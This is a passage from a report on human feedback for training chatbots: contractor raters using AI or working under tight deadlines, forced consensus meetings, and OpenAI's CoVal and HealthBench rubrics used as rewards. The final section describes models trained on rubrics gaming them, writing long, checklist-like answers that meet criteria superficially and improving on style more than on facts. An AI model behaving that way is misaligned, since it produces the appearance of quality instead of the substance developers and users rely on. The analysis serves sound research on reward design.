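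Raters sometimes get help with that guess from a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live. This context reduces users' privacy. Raters do not see usernames, and OpenAI uses a model to remove personal information from the conversations, but the company acknowledges that the model misses some details. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after publication. Users can opt out of having their conversations used to improve the models. Anthropic and Google also use human review, but Anthropic does so only for users who have opted in.

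OpenAI does not appear to have explained how many people judge each conversation, how it combines their scores, or whether it trains a reward model on the written critiques. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how much one careless score affects training.

### Dismissals for using AI

A week after the first report, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors had lost their jobs for having a chatbot do some of their work. Cox interviewed three people working on various OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. All three said they were told not to use AI, and two said people had been fired for it. One said this happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

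Contractors who review other contractors' work look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, too many dashes or other punctuation typical of AI, and tasks finished very quickly. A leaked document tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell suspected contractors which clues they found. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable. They also may not use Grammarly or AI translation when writing their own comments.

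The data company Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

The dismissals show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Raters who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged are easier to catch than those who rewrite it. Some dismissed raters may also be innocent, since practised raters work quickly and some people naturally write like a chatbot. One contractor said that when colleagues post an example on Slack and ask whether AI wrote it, the answer is usually yes, but those who answer are also guessing.

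Peer reviewers, like Project Lily's raters, give a score and explain it, so their use of AI gives some idea of how common it might be among contract raters. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21% of the peer reviews at a recent major AI conference were AI-generated. Reviewers are usually unpaid, however, and nobody dismisses them for finishing slowly, so the AI-generated share among contract raters could be higher or lower.

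Checks of consistency and agreement can catch a rater who clicks at random, but they may miss one who copies from a chatbot, especially if other raters use the same chatbot. Reviewers therefore have to rely largely on the writing, though good writing is weak evidence that the rater did the work. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-generated reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good, on every measure they could construct.

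Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who reported either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others rate prompts too. One such rater among hundreds does little harm, but a small minority can do a good deal. Under the earlier formula for equivalent error-free labels, if 5% of raters answer at random, the loss of information equals throwing away about 10% of all the labels. If 5% always choose the response they think is worse, it equals throwing away 19%.

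### What AI-written reasons do to the data

Even if AI reviews are good, a developer has reason to dismiss a rater for using one. It pays people for information that its models don't already provide, and it can obtain AI judgments itself for far less than the $50 or more an hour that Patel reports for Project Lily. The Skywork team got better training data when it gave raters AI assistants, but it had chosen the tools and knew that raters were using them. A developer that doesn't know raters are using a chatbot will count the chatbot's opinion as an additional human one.

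The damage depends on how much of the work the chatbot did. When it also picks the winner, raters' mistakes stop being independent. Suppose that two of the three raters in the earlier example, who are each right 84% of the time, copy from the same chatbot, which is just as accurate. Those two always agree and form the majority, so the label is right only 84% of the time instead of 93%. Yet average agreement rises from 73% to 82%, so a developer judging the data by agreement would think it had improved.

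Some raters may instead choose the response themselves and ask a chatbot only to explain the choice. The score is still the rater's own, but the explanation may give reasons the rater never had. Such explanations would mislead anyone who reads them to learn what people value, as NVIDIA did with its raters' justifications. They would also undermine training methods, such as the Qwen team's, that reward a model for finding the same faults as a person, because the model would be rewarded for matching a chatbot's list of faults.

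The ban on Grammarly is more reasonable than it sounds, because even light editing can change what a rater meant. Abdulhai and colleagues asked language models to revise essays that people had written in 2021. When told to correct only the grammar, the models still changed the meaning significantly. Their revisions also moved the essays in much the same direction, whereas people's revisions were smaller and more varied. In a separate experiment in which people wrote essays, extensive use of AI led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side on the question. A critique is less useful to a developer if it has lost its firm opinion or come to resemble everyone else's.

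The AI-generated peer reviews at the conference gave scores that averaged a point higher than the human ones, and put much less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the papers they covered. If chatbots rate responses the way they review papers, the extra point would cancel out when one rater scores all the responses to a prompt, but not when a developer compares scores across prompts. Different weights on the criteria are more serious because they can change which response wins. Project Lily asks people to notice AI-speak and false warmth, which a chatbot may judge poorly because they are its own habits.

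### Deadlines, expertise and changing rules

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the Guardian's article on Google's raters. The journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, for the article. GlobalLogic paid general raters from $16 an hour and "super raters", some with specialist knowledge, from $21. One worker described seeing a prompt and two responses, choosing the response that better followed the guidelines, and rating any violations.

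Another worker's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Reading two such responses takes about four minutes. If each contains ten factual claims, the 15-minute limit leaves 33 seconds to check each claim, down from 78, with no time left to choose a winner. A rater who runs out of time has to judge by what is quick to see, such as length, tone and layout.

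Raters can lack the knowledge a task requires. One super rater had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics despite having "no knowledge" of either. Another worker, a writer by profession, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Google's contractors used to let raters skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. In December 2024, Google ended this for Gemini and told raters to judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

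That note would let a developer keep a non-expert's rating but give it less weight. If someone exports the scores without the note, the rating looks the same as a specialist's. Adding more non-experts would not solve the problem, because people who can't check a claim tend to trust the same confident wording.

Such complaints go back to Gemini's predecessor, Bard. OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked, underpaid* quotes a Bloomberg report that contractors without specific expertise judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that they worked for two other companies, Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour.

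A survey suggests that the problem extends beyond a few unhappy employees. For its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America worked with the advocacy group TechEquity to survey 160 data workers in the United States and interview 15. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time.

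A union has an interest in reporting poor conditions, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to answer. The survey also covers other kinds of data work and measures opinions about accuracy, not accuracy itself. But unpaid waiting gives people a reason to accept whatever task appears, whether or not they are qualified, and to finish it quickly if another is available.

Higher pay may not be enough to prevent careless work. The contractor with the termination letter said they used AI because they "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. A Project Lily reviewer called that job "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other.

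Google's raters also complained about changing rules. For example, the Guardian reports that under guidelines GlobalLogic issued in April 2025, a response that repeated a user's hate speech did not count as a safety violation, provided the model had not produced the speech itself. One rater said that responses unacceptable the year before were now allowed. Google said that its hate speech policy had not changed.

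When a rule changes, earlier and later ratings of the same kind of response can contradict each other even if every rater follows the instructions. If a developer pools equal numbers of both, a reward model will learn that people are evenly split. Reliability weighting could make this worse by treating raters who worked mainly under one version of the rules as unreliable. Developers could avoid both mistakes by storing the guideline version with each rating.

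### Meetings that end in agreement

A GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that the company gave the same case to more than one rater, and that raters whose scores did not match held a "consensus meeting". In practice, the worker said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". This is one anonymous person's account, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the newspaper that such collaboration can improve accuracy, but that people with more motivation or cultural capital may sway the result.

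When two independent raters with the earlier accuracy of 84% agree, as they do on 73% of comparisons, they are both right 96% of the time. On the other 27%, exactly one of them is right. What happens to these disputed comparisons determines whether the second rater was worth paying for:

| How the project settles disputes | Final labels that are right | Recorded agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The more forceful rater wins, right or wrong | 84% | 100% |
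| Discussion finds the right answer three times in four | 91% | 100% |
| A third independent rater decides | 93% | 73% between the first two |

In the first row, the project has paid two people and held a meeting to get labels no better than one person's. The recorded agreement is still perfect, as it would be if discussion had worked well, so agreement recorded after a meeting doesn't show that the labels are accurate. It also hides which labels are doubtful, because those on which agreement was forced are right half the time and look the same as those on which both raters agreed from the start.

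The method in the third row needs an extra rating on only 27% of comparisons, which probably takes less time than having two raters meet. Discussion can still correct mistakes, as it did in the crowdsourcing experiments on deliberation, but a project should save the scores raters gave before meeting. Even those scores may not be fully independent if raters expect to defend them. A rater who is being timed and has a forceful colleague may avoid trouble by giving the score the colleague is likely to give.

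Google told the Guardian that raters' scores are among many data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, these ratings are mainly used to evaluate models. Meta's experiment on agreement suggested that poor labels can matter even more in evaluation than in training. If Google uses the results to decide which version to release, the more forceful rater's preferences will still influence what users get.

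## CoVal and HealthBench: turning ratings and reasons into written criteria

When Google's raters had to reconcile their scores, the final score did not show what either of them had wanted from the response. OpenAI has tried collecting that information directly. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what a chatbot should do and avoid when answering particular prompts, and turned the answers into rubrics. For HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test of medical advice, physicians wrote the criteria.

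A written criterion is easier to reuse than the justifications in NVIDIA's HelpSteer, which explain a choice between two particular responses. Other people can rate the criterion, and an AI model can check whether a new response meets it. Developers can therefore use rubrics as a reward in training. OpenAI did not train a model on CoVal, so the evidence on whether such training works comes from other projects.

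### How the crowd wrote its criteria

The prompts came from a survey described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The company asked over 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants. People largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

The prompts were synthetic and concerned matters on which values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. To get varied responses, the researchers had a model describe several views of the ideal answer and then write responses to suit them. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts and did the following for each:

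1. Rank four responses.
2. Rate six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant "avoid this", and a larger number meant that the participant cared more.
3. Write and rate further criteria, if they wished.

Participants did not see one another's criteria, so only its author rated each new one.

The researchers then used AI classifiers to remove entries that did not follow the instructions (such as "+1"), contradicted themselves, were unclear or had little to do with the prompt. That left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, which OpenAI released in two versions.

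The full version keeps an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, including some that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should leave out moral and religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context.

The core version keeps up to four criteria per prompt. An AI model, with human review, rewrote the criteria as things to do, merged duplicates and picked the highest-rated compatible ones. For the Senegal question, the core version requires a mention of gender equality, although the full version also includes a request to stick to the economic advantages. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample, so it affects minority views in much the same way as a majority label.

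### Turning the criteria into a score

For the full version, a response's score is

score = sum of (mean rating × n^(1/4)) over the criteria it meets / highest achievable sum

where n is the number of people who rated the criterion. Suppose a prompt about basic income has two criteria. Sixteen people rate "give arguments for and against", with a mean of 6. One person writes "explain where the idea came from" and rates it 10. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the first criterion is worth 6 × 2 = 12 points and the second 10 × 1 = 10. A response that meets only the first scores 12/22 = 0.55, and one that meets only the second scores 0.45.

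One enthusiastic person therefore counts for almost as much as 16 moderately supportive ones. If a criterion's weight grew in proportion to its number of raters, the one with 16 supporters would be worth 96 points and the one with a single enthusiastic rater would be worth 10. The choice of weighting matters because most of the criteria probably have a single rater. If all six ready-made criteria survived the cleaning, about nine of the average prompt's 15.4 criteria came from individual participants.

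The formula also hides the conflicts that the full version preserves. If eight people rate a criterion 8 and eight others rate it −8, its mean is zero and it has no effect on the score. A developer who wants to see how people disagree has to look at the individual ratings.

For the core version, the score is just the share of criteria that the response meets.

### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

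To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with 140 of the prompts and 982 participants, of whom 685 had taken part before and 297 were new. They took the response that the first group had ranked highest and used a model to rewrite it in two ways. One rewrite incorporated up to three of the crowd's criteria. The other went through the same number of revisions, but only to make the response clearer and more helpful. Participants ranked the original and the two rewrites.

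When one response scored higher than another, individual participants preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also combined everyone's rankings by averaging each response's position. This combined ranking matched the order given by the full version's scores for 75% of pairs, and by the core version's scores for 76%.

A crowd is easier to predict because its combined ranking averages out individual differences. Suppose that in every pair 70% of people prefer the more popular response. A perfect forecast of the crowd's favourite would still be wrong about 30% of individuals. If the score picks the crowd's favourite 75% of the time, it will match a randomly chosen person

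0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60%

of the time. The two results may therefore reflect the same level of skill. In this example, each is halfway between guessing and the best possible result, which is 100% for the crowd and 70% for an individual.

Two people picked at random would agree 0.70² + 0.30² = 58% of the time, so the score would predict a participant's choice slightly better than another participant's choice would. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI plots the actual agreement between raters without stating the figure, but it shows why 60% can be a respectable result on contested questions.

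One weakness of the test is that one of the three responses was written to satisfy the criteria, and people may have liked it for being longer or more detailed. The researchers do not report how often it beat the rewrite that ignored the criteria, which would be the clearest check. On the four responses in the original study, the scores agreed with the crowd's ranking on only 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the core version, even though the same people had supplied the criteria. Those responses also had a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to rank. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly.

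Rubrics make it easier to see why one response scores higher than another. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5's thinking version met all four core criteria. Its chat version met two, because it neither encouraged the parent to express unconditional love nor provided a short script.

The same example shows how the checking can go wrong. The chat version got credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, but its published answer says only that people deserve kindness and respect. That criterion is also in tension with another in the same core set, which calls for a neutral tone without personal opinions.

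### HealthBench: criteria from physicians

HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and an AI model decides whether a response meets it. The physicians supplied professional knowledge, which other physicians can correct, unlike the personal preferences that CoVal's participants reported.

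HealthBench Consensus, one part of the test, uses 34 criteria on matters such as when to refer someone to emergency care. According to an OpenAI chart, at least two physicians validated each criterion. To check the AI grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether responses met these criteria.

Even when physicians agreed on a criterion, they sometimes disagreed on whether a response met it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians gave different verdicts in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians who answered at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Their actual agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of about 0.36. The raters in OpenAI's early studies had a kappa of 0.46, but they did a different task.

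OpenAI measured its grader with macro F1. The F1 score for each verdict, "met" or "not met", combines the share of the grader's uses of that verdict that were right with the share of true cases it found. Macro F1 averages the two scores, so the rarer verdict counts equally. GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.709, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model, and 0.672 for the physicians.

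A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other by reliably giving the most common verdict, just as a score can predict CoVal's participants better than another participant does. These results therefore do not show that the graders have better medical judgement than the physicians. Almost all cases had just two physicians, and when they disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so even a perfect grader would differ from about 11% of the individual verdicts.

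Scores also depend on which grader a developer uses. MeditronFO's grader scored one OpenAI model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's grader did on the consensus criteria, but apparently higher on the full test, so a constant correction would not make the two graders' scores match.

Weighting physicians by reliability would probably achieve little here. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

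Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference, with disagreement in 13.4% of cases. Writing clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement more than recruiting different physicians, although missing or ambiguous context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

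### Using a rubric as the reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics can train a model as well as evaluate one. In the simplest version of their method, an AI judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

R = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One question in their data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Suppose the rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to each of two essential criteria, using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq (milliequivalents) in the first four hours. It gives 0.7 to an important criterion, explaining why the first dose is only a partial correction, and 0.3 to an optional one, interpreting the patient's base deficit. A response that meets every criterion except the explanation scores 2.3/3.0 = 0.77.

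In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This did slightly better overall and is the version in the comparison below. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on another 1,000:

| What the AI judge saw when scoring a response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
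| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with physician-written criteria beat training on plain scores by almost 11 points. But the plain scores came from an AI judge, so the result does not show that criteria are better than ratings from people. HealthBench also marks responses against physicians' criteria, which favours a model trained on similar ones. There is some evidence that the benefit is broader. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, models trained with science rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on plain scores.

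The physicians' criteria did no better than those a model wrote using a reference answer, even though the test used criteria in the physicians' style. The 1.1-point difference is too small to rank the two. A set-up that looks much the same scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper, 1.3 points higher than in the table.

Model-written criteria still relied on human expertise, because the reference answers stood in for expert guidance. Without those answers, criteria from OpenAI's o3-mini led to a score of about 32%, while criteria from GPT-4o led to 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' criteria. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave 20.4%. If a developer already has good expert answers, having a model turn them into criteria may work better than training a model to imitate them, and may be cheaper than asking experts to write rubrics.

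Criteria specific to the prompt worked better than a fixed list for every question, with items such as "concise" and "correct". The labels that marked criteria as essential or optional mattered less, and the score was higher without them, at 38.8%.

### Where models miss what people want

The case for human-written criteria looks much stronger in *RubricBench* by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Its 1,147 pairs of responses are deliberately difficult. In many, for example, the worse response is longer or better formatted. Two people independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer kept those on which they agreed. AI judges then chose between the responses with no criteria, with their own or with the human ones:

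| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with criteria the judges generated themselves. Generating more criteria did not close the gap. In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the chatbot to ask for the rate, while the model's criteria check the arithmetic and so favour a response that invents a rate of 3%.

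This gap is far larger than the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One reason may be that RubricBench selects pairs that judges tend to get wrong, whereas most responses in training are easier to tell apart. *RubricBench* also did not train a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the advantage would remain if the rubrics were used as a training reward.

Models can write better criteria if they learn from human choices. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used over 36,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3. A model proposed criteria that distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one, and a program learned how much weight to give each criterion and which six to use for a new prompt. The program repeatedly returned to the pairs it still got wrong or only narrowly right. *OpenRubrics* (2025) had earlier also produced criteria by contrasting chosen and rejected responses, and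 kept only those that reproduced the recorded preference.

With these learned criteria, a judge got 82.8% of RubricBench's pairs right, compared with 83.1% for the same judge with human criteria. Weighting all six learned criteria equally cut accuracy to 64.3%, so weights mattered much more here than for Gunjal and colleagues. On safety, the learned criteria did worse, with 83.8% accuracy against 92.5% for the human criteria. The judge was right only with the learned criteria on about 13% of all pairs, only with the human criteria on about another 13%, and with neither on just 3.7%, which suggests that a developer could benefit from combining the two sets. Sun and colleagues did not train a chatbot either.

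The results for particular fields are mixed. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics lacked the clinical detail of human ones. *Writer-R1* (2026) used criteria as feedback for revising creative and other open-ended writing, and whether human or model-written criteria worked better depended on the model doing the writing. Revisions by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.864 with a small model's criteria and 0.838 with human-curated ones, but revisions by LongCat-Flash-Chat scored higher with the human criteria.

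### What later training experiments add

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. The share of criteria the model met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its scores on two tests from other developers also rose, by 8.4 and 10.1 points.

The experts tested each criterion before use. They marked a response by hand, checked that the AI grader agreed, then edited the response in a way that should change the verdict and checked whether it did. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader flagged the phrase "his heart", so the criterion's author had to define alliteration more precisely. Such checks might have caught the generous verdict in the CoVal example.

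The experiment supports training on expert criteria, but the researchers ran it only once and did not compare this with training on model-written criteria or plain ratings. They work for Surge AI, which supplies this kind of data.

A much smaller amount of expert work may be enough for a narrow task. At the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked an AI judge's scores against expert grades the team had set aside. Training with these criteria and an automatic measure of search quality improved results by up to 6% on one search test and 6.7% on another, compared with training on pass-or-fail rewards.

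Part of the benefit comes from having more than two possible rewards. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses. If each of eight responses has a 10% chance of passing, all eight will fail 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. A finer score can still identify the best of the failures. In the Vanguard experiment, rewards differed within 44% of groups with the combined score, but within only 6.5% with pass or fail. The automatic measure also had more than two possible values, so the result does not show how much the experts' reasons contributed.

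Models can also learn the easier parts of a rubric first. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a model with a set of 402 prompts and expert-written criteria, with a fifth of the prompts held back for testing. The average score in training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but continued to fail some about content and facts.

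Hitzig and colleagues warn of a similar problem if developers train chatbots on CoVal. A chatbot could learn to write long, checklist-like answers that meet each criterion superficially. The full version makes this more likely, because a response would have to be very long to satisfy a dozen or more criteria. The core version reduces this risk, but a chatbot trained on it would learn the dominant view on questions chosen because people disagree about them.
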